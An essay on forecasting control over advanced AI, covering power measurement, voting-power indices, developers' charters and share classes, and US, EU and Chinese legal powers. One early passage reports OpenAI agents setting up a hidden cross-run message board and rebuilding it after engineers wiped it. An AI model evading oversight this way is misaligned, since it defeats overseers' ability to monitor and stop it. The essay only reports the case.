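# Forecasting who will control advanced AI systems

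## What control over AI means and how its distribution is measured

Control over an AI system is the ability to decide whether anyone builds, releases, changes, uses or stops it, and to make that decision take effect. Several kinds of actor have some of this ability over today's most capable systems. A few companies, the frontier developers, train the models. Other firms make the chips and run the data centres needed for training. Governments write laws, buy AI products and can restrict the trade in chips, while businesses, hospitals and public agencies use the models. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Simon Chesterman (2026) writes that a small number of private companies make many of the consequential decisions: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He writes that states keep formidable powers over markets,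 infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves.

Whether this division will last matters to anyone designing rules around it. A law that puts duties on private developers may do little if governments end up running the largest training projects. A forecaster can start from a control map, a dated record of who can make which decisions about which systems, and then estimate how much of the map will still be true at a later date. Both steps depend on what counts as control.

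### Ownership, influence and the off switch

Ownership is a claim on an asset and its income. It often brings control, but an investor can hold a large stake in a developer and have no say over when it releases a model, because voting power need not be proportional to investment. Influence is the ability to make a decision more or less likely without being able to determine it. An outside evaluator who publishes a warning about a model has influence, but the developer can still release the model.

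*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control, which exists if someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Either can exist without the other. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, but the draft leaves open who at Microsoft can order a shutdown. OpenAI had the opposite problem that summer. Nobody disputed its right to stop its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from communicating across evaluation runs, but an attempt to do so failed. The agents had set up a message board across runs that the company meant to keep separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service they had used and wiped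 the board, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

### Development, deployment and outcomes

"Control over AI" covers many separate decisions. It helps to sort them by what they are decisions about.

| Object of control | Typical decisions |
|---|---|
| Development | Whether to start a training run and how large to make it; which training data and environments to use; which safety tests to run; whether to halt the run |
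| Deployment | Whether to release a model and to whom; whether to publish its parameters; what terms of use to set; whether agents may operate outside a test environment; when to withdraw the model or shut it down |
| Outcomes | Whether a bank or hospital acts on a model's output; whether an agent may move data, spend money or alter a live system; who can overrule it, halt it or undo what it did |

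The order of decisions matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make it almost inevitable. Some decisions also cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, which others can run and alter without permission, no one can recall the copies.

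The organisation that controls an AI model often does not control the outcomes of its use. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, contrasts the provider, which sees a model's dangers earliest, with the deployer, which knows the contract, the local law and the chain of approval behind a particular action. He compares public frameworks and finds that the European Union's leans towards the provider, though it also gives deployers duties of oversight and monitoring. The risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, and Singapore's framework for AI agents lean strongly towards the deployer. Wang writes from a company and is arguing for his own governance scheme, so his conclusion that deployers should have final authority warrants some caution. NIST's framework is also voluntary, and it can set out who ought to answer for an action without establishing who would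 prevail in a dispute. Even a deployer that decides every use of a model, such as a hospital, may have no control over whether the provider keeps offering it.

### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the right to make decisions under a law, charter or contract. Effective control is the ability to get a decision carried out when others resist it, whether or not one has that right. Max Weber similarly defined power as the chance of people to realise their own will even against the opposition of others, in a passage quoted in *Basics of Studying Power* by the sociologist G. William Domhoff.

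The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), gave the idea a form that allows measurement. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep right anyway; a policeman who diverts them into a side street does. A useful statement about power then has to give its base (the resources behind it), its means (the threat or promise that puts the base to use), its scope (the responses it affects) and its amount. Dahl expresses the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

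M = P(B responds, if A acts) − P(B responds, if A does not act)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 0.99, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is the difference, 0.98. The same subtraction works for AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would delay a release with probability 0.9 if a government agency ordered it to, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The agency's power over that decision through the order is 0.7. The statute that lets the agency issue the order gives it formal authority, but it can have that authority even if an order would barely change the probability of a delay, in which case M is close to zero.

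M is harder to measure from a historical record than its formula makes it seem. Dahl deliberately left aside whether power is a kind of cause, and an agency that orders delays only after learning that the developer has already chosen to delay would have a high M despite changing nothing. Checking who acted first partly guards against this error. At Dahl's imaginary XYZ Corporation, the president announces each new policy and the top officials comply at once, but the head of sales has proposed every one of those policies to him beforehand. The order of events suggests that power lies with the sales department, even though the organisation chart points to the president.

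Anticipation causes the reverse error. A developer that expects a refusal may never ask for permission, leaving no order to count. David Baldwin writes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl revised his definition in 1976 to start from what A prefers, partly because this made it easier to take account of people who adjust to A's wishes in advance.

### Matters that never reach a decision

In the best-known application of his ideas, Dahl studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and asked who had successfully initiated proposals. The most influential people differed from one area to the next. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, noted that sociologists consistently found power in local communities to be highly centralised, while political scientists consistently found it widely diffused. They objected that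 Dahl had looked at proposals that people made or vetoed but had ignored the ability to keep a proposal from coming up at all. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), accepted this objection and argued that power also works by shaping what people want, so that they never form a grievance.

Baldwin thinks Bachrach and Baratz's quarrel with Dahl was about how to measure power and had little to do with the concept itself. Dahl's 1957 definition is wide enough to include control of the agenda, as Lukes later admitted, and Bachrach and Baratz had criticized only one of the six measures Dahl used in New Haven. Baldwin seems right, and the objection is then useful as a warning about measurement, because a list of the decisions a company's board made will leave out a training run that nobody proposed to pause.

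Silence on an issue is also weak evidence of control. Lukes cited steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air, as a case of hidden domination. Baldwin replies that this assumes there was no trade-off between clean air and jobs. Similarly, a legislature may never debate a licensing law for AI because of industry pressure or because its members think licensing is a bad idea.

No single sign of power is reliable, so Domhoff recommends using several that have different weaknesses. He lists four: who benefits, who holds important positions, who wins disputes, and who has a reputation for power among informed observers. People can benefit by accident, office-holders may have only formal authority, some of what happens in a dispute stays hidden, and reputations depend on whom the researcher asks. A claim about who controls AI is better supported if company charters, ownership data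 and the results of actual disputes all point to the same party.

### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a test specifically for control over AI. A person has control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what was done, and have something to lose by failing to act. The abilities to detect and challenge are common, but the ability to stop the system is rare. Independent evaluators can look for problems and warn about them, but as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can see, no frontier developer has yet described who outside the company could stop a system.

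They ask for four things in any answer: a named person, the date the arrangement came into force, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that the holder has used or has tested under independent observation. If the stop has been neither used nor tested, the answer can say so. The number could be how many decisions changed after a challenge. They consider this more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops may result from vigilant supervision or from poor work earlier in the process. Control also depends on understanding a problem in time to act. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, the engineers had the authority to intervene but lacked the understanding that would have prompted them to do so. If a decision cannot be undone, only the power to prevent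 it counts as control.

For mapping control, the most valuable part of this is the requirement that a power to stop AI has been used or tested, because it separates powers with a record from those that exist only on paper. In banking, for example, the Swiss supervisor FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023. A successful stop is good evidence of control, but a power that has never been used may be either ineffective or so credible that nobody provokes its use.

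Requiring the holder to have "something to lose" also makes accountability part of the definition. That suits the paper's purpose, which is reform. (Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.) For a forecast, the requirement is better left out. A ruler or chief executive who answers to no one may have complete control in the ordinary sense, and a forecast needs to find out whether the people in control are accountable, not settle the question by definition.

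### Measuring concentration

Once it is clear who can make a given decision, the next step is to describe how widely that ability is spread. The simplest summary is the top share, the percentage that the largest holder or the largest few have. Competition authorities prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which takes every holder into account. The US Justice Department's *Applying the Merger Guidelines* defines it as the sum of the squares of the market shares. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent the index is

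1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index is 10,000 for a single holder, 2,000 for five equal holders, and 1,667 for six. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the effective number of holders, which is the number of equal holders that would produce the same index. In the example, this is about 3.3, below the actual four because the shares are unequal. If the two smallest holders merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 400 points, and the effective number would fall to 2.9.

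The Justice Department treats a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold helps officials decide when to presume that a merger harms competition, and it has no special meaning for control over AI. Shares can also be a misleading measure of control. For example, where a simple majority decides, a split of 51 to 49 gives about two effective holders, although one of them decides everything. The index also does not show who holds which share. It would stay at 3,000 if the largest and smallest holders changed places, so a correct forecast of concentration can still be wrong about who is in charge.

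The larger problem is that the answer changes with the decision. Take four imaginary developers, A to D, and three decisions.

| Decision, and what the shares measure | A | B | C | D | Index | Effective holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting large training runs (share of computing capacity) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Releasing a model of the most capable class (only A has one) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
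| Setting terms of use (share of customers) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 | 4.0 |

Looking only at the release decision would suggest a monopoly, while looking only at terms of use would suggest an even spread. Averaging the rows gives about 2.7 effective holders, which doesn't match any of the three decisions. Dahl had the same problem when he compared his own power with that of the New Haven police. He could get ten students to take an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the police could keep about half the student parkers near his office from overstaying the limit, but he saw no valid way to say who had more power. Scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability do not combine into one scale, so a control map needs a separate entry for each decision.

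### What a forecast has to fix

Nobody can score the forecast "Governments will control AI by 2030", because its author could defend it after almost any outcome. A scorable forecast specifies the actor, the decision, the date, any condition on which the forecast depends, and the threshold for what counts. For example, a question about nationalisation would specify whether a minority government stake is enough.

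One such question would be: if Congress has passed no AI licensing law by the end of 2027, will a US federal agency order one of the five developers with the most computing capacity to withhold a finished model during 2028, and will the developer comply for at least thirty days? Here the actor is a federal agency and the decision is whether to release a model. The thirty-day requirement distinguishes effective control from an order that the company ignores. The question resolves to yes or no on 31 December 2028, but is void if Congress passes such a law by the end of 2027. A common scoring method is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 0.2 would receive a penalty of 0.04 if the answer was no and 0.64 if it was yes.

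Dahl's two probabilities are already close to this form, since each is the probability of a response under a stated condition. But M depends on both, and in any single case the agency either issues its order or does not, so the outcome can only be used to score the forecast for the condition that occurred. Estimating how much difference the order made requires many comparable cases, or an argument about what the developer would have done without it.

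## Charters, share classes and statutes

Formal authority is the easiest part of a control map to fill in, because companies and legislatures write it down. A company's main document is its certificate of incorporation, or charter, which creates the classes of shares and fixes what each class may vote on. Bylaws set procedures for meetings, committees and officers. A company about to list its shares publishes a prospectus (in the United States, on Form S-1), and every year after that it sends shareholders a proxy statement naming the largest holders and the directors up for election. Contracts with investors can add rights, such as a veto or a licence to use a model, but statutes outrank all of these documents.

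Private companies publish less, but Delaware, the legal home of both OpenAI and Anthropic, supplies copies of certificates to anyone who pays for them. Willison (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's certificate that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. In 2021 the company's stated purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 speaks of humanity's long-term benefit. Such checks are worth repeating, because a private company need not announce an amendment. Elon Musk's xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in Nevada by May 2024, and the change became widely known only in August 2025, after reporters read the state's records. (A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.)

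For each developer, a forecaster needs to know who elects and removes the directors, who can change the rules for doing so, what powers outsiders hold by contract, and which of these terms are unpublished. Directors come first because, although they may never vote on a particular training run or release, they choose the chief executive, who runs the rest of the company.

### Shares, votes and the Banzhaf index

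Shareholdings are a poor guide to who wins a vote, partly because shares can carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, sketches a company with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 0.2 percent of its shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 0.2 percent would have two-thirds of the votes.

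Even where every share has one vote, a holder's percentage can mislead. A holder has power over a vote if adding their shares to one side can turn it from losing to winning. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 in an article on weighted voting in legislatures, counts how often that happens. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down each holder's votes and the number needed to win.
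2. List every possible group of holders and mark the ones that have enough votes.
3. In each winning group, find the members whose departure would make it lose. These members are critical.
4. Count how many times each holder is critical and divide by the total for all holders.

Suppose A has 45 percent of the votes, B has 35 and C has 20, and a simple majority decides. The winning groups are A and B (80 percent), A and C (65), B and C (55), and all three together. In each pair both members are critical, since neither can win alone. In the group of three no one is critical, since any two can win without the third. That makes six critical positions in total, and each holder has two of them, so each has a power index of one-third, even though C has less than half of A's votes.

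The count is also related to Dahl's measure M from the previous section. If B and C each vote by tossing a coin, a proposal passes with probability 3/4 when A supports it and 1/4 when A opposes it. The difference, 0.5, is A's M, and B and C have the same M.

Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company's equity but holds 50.1 percent of the votes through special shares, while two investors hold 30 and 19.9 percent of the votes. The founder is critical to every winning group and neither investor is ever critical, so the founder has an index of 1 and the investors have 0. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the same votes, however, is about 3,800, which is equivalent to 2.6 effective holders.

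Shareholders' power depends as much on the threshold for passing a decision as on how many votes they hold. Some charters require two-thirds of the votes or more for an amendment, so the same holders can have different power over amendments than over decisions that need a simple majority.

| Votes (percent) | Index under simple majority | Index if two-thirds must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
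| 50.1, 30, 19.9 | 1, 0, 0 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |

Under the two-thirds rule, the founder can block any amendment but needs the vote of one of the investors to pass one. Under the same rule, C in the first row loses all power. A single company can need separate calculations for electing directors, approving mergers and amending the charter.

The index treats every combination of holders as equally likely, which is rarely true. Small investors often do not vote, so a holder with 45 percent of the votes can win almost every time if the rest are spread among many such investors. Family members or co-founders may always vote together, in which case the analyst should count them as one holder. The analyst can find the votes and the threshold in the documents, but has to judge who votes as a bloc.

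### Anthropic

Anthropic's documents are among the most recent. The company filed an amended prospectus on 2 November 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* uses that prospectus to describe the company's five classes of common shares.

| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share; together 49.9 percent on general matters |
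| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | No | 50.1 percent on general matters |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None on ordinary matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A table of equity or of votes on general matters would show the trust holding nothing, so a researcher has to read the clause on electing directors to find its power. Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, but their Class N shares give them no ordinary vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that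 the votes of the trust and of Founder LLC do not depend on any economic stake and that new share issues cannot dilute those votes.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company's outside lawyers described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a body of experts who would gain the power to elect a board majority over time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provides for five members with no financial interest in the company. Under the original design, the trustees choose their own successors, so shareholders do not vote on who serves.

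The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and a board majority could then vote to dismiss him. The four can outvote the other three if they vote together, but any one of them can give the other three a majority by siding with them. Directors also owe their legal duties to the company and need not follow the trust's wishes.

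The founders decide most other shareholder questions, including who fills the remaining three seats. Each of the seven founders, including Amodei, the chief executive, has only one vote within Founder LLC, and a majority of them directs the whole 50.1 percent. If six founders each voted yes or no at random, they would tie in 20 of the 64 possible combinations, so the seventh would decide the result 31 percent of the time. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the founders' combined stake at about 10 percent of the company. Their holdings are nearly equal, so four founders who together own between 5 and 6 percent of the equity can settle any general vote.

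Nasdaq classifies Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The trust and the founders are therefore less separate in practice than the two share classes suggest.

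Who can change these rules is harder to establish. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights, but a charter can set conditions under which those rights lapse. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' influence would come through Class E shares, which he says are almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. If he is right and each of the three groups votes as a bloc, any two can defeat the third. Each would then have an index of one-third, as in the example of 45, 35 and 20 percent. The trust would still ordinarily elect the board majority, but only as long as the founders or the employees allowed it.

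Earlier versions of the charter also let others change the trust's position. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site with machine-checked entries, lists two alternative thresholds for doing so from November 2025: 75 percent of the voting stock in the founders' hands, or 85 percent of voting power. Those figures predate the company's listing and its new share classes, so anyone drawing a current map should check the new certificate before using them.

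Under Anthropic's documents, the Class F share expires once most of the founders have gone, and Class E expires with it. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with only one group up for election each year, which slows down anyone trying to replace the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point. Forecasters can read the charter as a conditional prediction that if enough founders leave and nobody amends the rules, authority over general votes will pass from seven named people to the ordinary shareholders, while the trust keeps its board majority. It is uncertain when the founders will leave and whether the rules will survive until then.

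### OpenAI

Since its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which runs the business. The foundation emerged with about 26 percent of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27 percent. But Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring, stated that the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and the foundation can also remove them. The terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced mention no right for Microsoft to do either.

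Microsoft's formal authority is over deployment. The October 2025 terms gave it a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so it can build them into its own services. The licence lets Microsoft decide how to use existing models, but not order OpenAI to train or withhold the next one. This authority therefore belongs in a separate row of a control map from the foundation's power over the board.

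The foundation also has a safety and security committee. Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorney general, the committee can require safeguards for a model, up to halting its release. Few developer documents identify so clearly a body that can stop a release. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, so it is not the external stopping mechanism that Rosenbacke and colleagues looked for and could not find.

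Authority over OpenAI ultimately rests with the foundation's directors, who choose their own successors. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board, so the people who could remove the company's directors were largely those directors themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have no general right to run the company, but they can enforce the foundation's duties as a charity. Both obtained written commitments from OpenAI as part of the restructuring.

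Changes since then are hard to follow. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a prospectus. Because the filing is not public, outsiders cannot use it to check the current share classes, the holders' stakes or the rules for amending them. OpenAI was also discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration, on terms that neither side had disclosed. The effect of such a stake on control might depend more on whether it carried votes or a veto than on its size.

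Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on guardians of a company's mission who can override its investors. Only three for-profit companies, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, have ever had such guardians. According to Fortune, one arrangement failed spectacularly and another broke down once, and Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation leaves the underlying problem unsolved. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such guardians keep their authority, but they suggest that a map should not assume a trust's board rights will last as long as an ordinary majority shareholding, for which there are many more precedents.

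### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Ordinary founder control is easier to assess. Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. At the end of 2024, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the votes through their Class B shares, with roughly 6 percent of the equity. Acting together, they can elect or remove every director and pass any resolution that needs a simple majority.

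Neither Page nor Brin alone has a majority of Alphabet's votes. If all the other shareholders voted as one bloc, any two of Page, Brin and that bloc would win, and each would have a power index of one-third. But the other shareholders are thousands of funds and individuals who rarely agree, so the two founders have more power than the index indicates. Control of Alphabet therefore depends on an alliance. A quarrel, a death or a large sale of shares by either man would change who can win a vote, even if nobody amended the charter.

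Mark Zuckerberg's Class B shares in Meta also carry ten votes each, and in 2025 they gave him about 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the equity. His index is 1 on matters that need a simple majority, so he can replace the whole board without anyone else's votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* names him and Evan Spiegel of Snap among the founders with supervoting shares, which it describes as common in technology companies, where they protect founders from shareholder pressure.

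SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. xAI no longer has outside shareholders, so the relevant document is SpaceX's prospectus. It describes two voting classes of shares, which give Musk well over half of the votes. Only Class B holders can remove him as a director or chief executive, and he dominates that class. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this concentration in one man with Anthropic's plan to spread founder control among seven people.

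For all three companies, the filings cover the parent in detail but contain little about the AI unit inside it. They show who could replace the board, but not who approves a release at Google DeepMind or whether a safety team there can delay one. Internal policies determine both, and management can usually change them without asking shareholders or telling the public.

### Alibaba

Alibaba is a useful case among Chinese developers because it files annual reports in the United States as well as Hong Kong. It trains the Qwen models, many of them open-weight. Its articles of association give the Alibaba Partnership, a group drawn mainly from senior managers, the exclusive right to nominate a simple majority of the board. A forecaster who looked only at votes would miss this and focus on the large institutional investors, because each ordinary share has one vote.

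Shareholders vote on these nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else as an interim director until the next annual meeting. If its nominees fall below a majority of the board, it can appoint additional directors without shareholder approval. Removing these rights from the articles takes 95 percent of the votes cast at a general meeting, so any bloc with more than 5 percent of those votes can prevent it.

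Like Anthropic's trust, the partnership has a right to choose directors that does not depend on how many shares it holds. But the partnership's members are company insiders who own stock. The similarity in form is weak evidence of how the two bodies would use their power.

Alibaba's documents also have gaps. China bars foreigners from owning some businesses that need special licences, so Alibaba controls its businesses of this kind through contracts with Chinese companies whose legal owners are individuals. Alibaba warns in its annual reports that Chinese authorities could decide the contracts are invalid. State investors can also have more authority than a table of shareholders would suggest. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

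### What the US president may order

Governments have authority over all of these companies even when they own no shares in them. Bostrom writes that a host government can block a developer from pursuing certain lines of work or selling certain products, and can require measures against espionage. This fairly describes a state whose legislature is willing to act, but current American law gives the president narrower powers.

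The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which on a broad reading might include data-centre capacity. A federal agency could use the act to get priority over other customers for a model that a developer already sells. Its claim to an unreleased model is weaker. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, or something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years, unless the department directs otherwise.

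The act also allows the government to demand information. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the statute did not change. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an entry based on them should state when they expire.

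Before using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could use the act to stop a foreign investment in a developer, or to prevent an American company from dealing with a foreign one, but it does not authorise him to take over an American company. Courts can also read the act more narrowly than a president does, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it held that the act gave no authority to impose tariffs.

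Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send chips, software or technology abroad. In January 2025 it wrote a rule that would have covered the parameters of the most capable closed models, and in May it announced it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply. The department can still write another. The act also exempts such decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court, so the department could use this power more quickly than most.

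None of the three statutes plainly allows the president to forbid an American company to train a model in the United States or to offer it to American customers. He might achieve the same result indirectly, for example by allocating the company's data centres to someone else, but the company could then ask a court whether the statute allows that. The Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because no statute had authorised it. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a licensing law, so forecasting a change of formal authority in the United States partly means forecasting what Congress will do.

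Bostrom wants the American government to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise a leading AI company or impose special taxes on it. The promise would make a takeover harder, but a later Congress could repeal the law, so a forecaster should expect it only to delay one. He also suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglects its purpose. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum holding can bring such suits (for a listed company, the lesser of 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth), so a government would have to buy shares first.

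### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers have had duties under the act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk. Its strongest measure is to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

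On paper, the Commission's recall power is a clearer power to stop deployment than any the US president has. But it covers only the European market, and a developer could respond by leaving and selling elsewhere. It does not extend to halting a training run in Texas, though a fine based on worldwide turnover gives the Commission some influence over the company running it.

China requires permission closer to the start of deployment. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice the registration works as an approval, because the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices test the model's answers before accepting it. Authorities can later order a provider to correct or suspend its service. The rules exempt research and internal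 use that does not reach the public in mainland China. Under these rules, Alibaba needs approval to open a chatbot to Chinese users but not to train the model.

European and Chinese authorities have more explicit power over deployment than over development. In the United States, government power over either depends on broad readings of statutes written for other purposes. A persistence forecast based on the legal text is that companies in all three places will continue to decide whether to start a training run. This forecast is less reliable for China, where party bodies inside companies and unpublished instructions from officials can matter as much as published rules.

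### Loyalty, secret terms and unused powers

The documents do not show whom people will follow. Anthropic's core group has stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times. If all seven founders always vote the same way, the 31 percent chance of deciding a vote is meaningless, and Founder LLC should appear on the map as a single actor. Personal loyalty can also override a formal right. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

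Secret terms also make forecasting harder, because a missing document might confirm the published terms or reverse them. For years, outsiders could not read Anthropic's full trust agreement, which allowed the company, and groups of shareholders with a large enough stake for long enough, to enforce the trust's obligations. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raises the suspicion that investors could use this provision to control the trustees. It also reports someone else's more benign legal reading, that the clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. The analysis treats this reading as reassuring but unverified. A forecaster in this position should assign a probability to the trust's authority and name the document that would settle the question.

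The same analysis noted that the trust had not filled a vacant board seat. The reason could have been caution, a slow search or reluctance to use its power, and the certificate is consistent with all three. The certificate also doesn't show how much an objection from the trust would change the probability of a decision, which is the quantity Dahl calls M.

Each entry on the map could show when a power was last used, beside its legal source. For the Commission's power to recall a model, the entry would list the source (AI Act, Article 93), what it covers (deployment in the EU), when it becomes enforceable (2 August 2026), and the date of the first order, left blank if there has been none. Two actors with equally strong legal wording could then get different forecasts if one has already made a developer comply and the other has never tried.

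## Ownership networks, chips and data centres

An AI developer depends on shareholders, chip makers and data centre owners, and some of them may be able to stop its work regardless of its charter. Researchers who study corporate ownership infer control from shareholdings, which are one of these dependencies. Suppose A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 30 percent of C. A's economic claim on C is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. But if a majority stake gives A full control of B, A decides how B votes its shares in C and so controls 30 percent of the votes there. B's other owners hold 40 percent of B but have no say in how it casts those votes.

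### Tracing control through shareholdings

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston applied this reasoning to the world economy in *The network of global corporate control* (2011). They selected 43,060 transnational corporations from Orbis, a commercial database that covered about 37 million companies and people in 2007. They then followed every ownership link down to subsidiaries and up to shareholders, which produced a network of 600,508 members and about a million links.

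They tried three rules for turning a shareholding into control. The linear rule sets control equal to the percentage held. The threshold rule gives full control to a holder with more than half the shares and none to the rest. The relative rule squares each holder's share and divides the result by the sum of all the squares, so a modest stake gives a lot of control if the others are tiny. The table applies the rules to A, B and C, assuming that small investors with 1 percent each own the remaining shares of B and C.

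| Rule | A's control of B | B's control of C | A's control of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Threshold | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative | 99% | 93% | 92% |

To see how much of the economy a shareholder controls, Vitali and colleagues add up the revenue of the firms below it:

c(i) = Σ C(i,j) × [v(j) + c(j)]

Here C(i,j) is i's control of firm j, v(j) is j's revenue, and c(j) is the revenue j controls through its own shareholdings. If B has revenue of $10 billion and C has $50 billion, then under the linear rule A controls 0.6 × (10 + 0.3 × 50), or $15 billion, of revenue.

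The formula overcounts when firms own shares in each other, because it counts the same control again on each pass around the loop. In a six-firm illustration where each firm is worth 1, it gives one firm control over a value of 54. The main correction deletes the links that lead back to a firm before calculating that firm's control, which reduces the 54 to 3.7.

Vitali and colleagues found that 737 holders had 80 percent of the control over the revenue of all the transnational corporations. The choice of rule made little difference, as the linear rule gave 763 holders and the relative rule 648. They also found a core of 1,318 companies that all owned shares in one another, directly or indirectly. Within this core, 147 companies, most of them financial, held nearly 40 percent of the total control. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) uses the same approach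 to trace how control over companies such as Enel, the Italian energy group, passes through chains of intermediaries across borders.

Vitali and colleagues measure how much value a shareholder is able to influence, whether or not it does so. The measure therefore counts banks and fund managers that hold shares in thousands of companies, even if they do not steer them. Vitali and colleagues add that large holders can also press managers informally. The voting evidence they cite is mixed. Fidelity's fund voted against management on 33 percent of governance proposals, while eleven other funds averaged over 60 percent. They also acknowledge that no study had shown whether the core ever acted as a bloc. Their argument establishes potential influence, but control would require the holders to agree on what they want and get it when managers resist.

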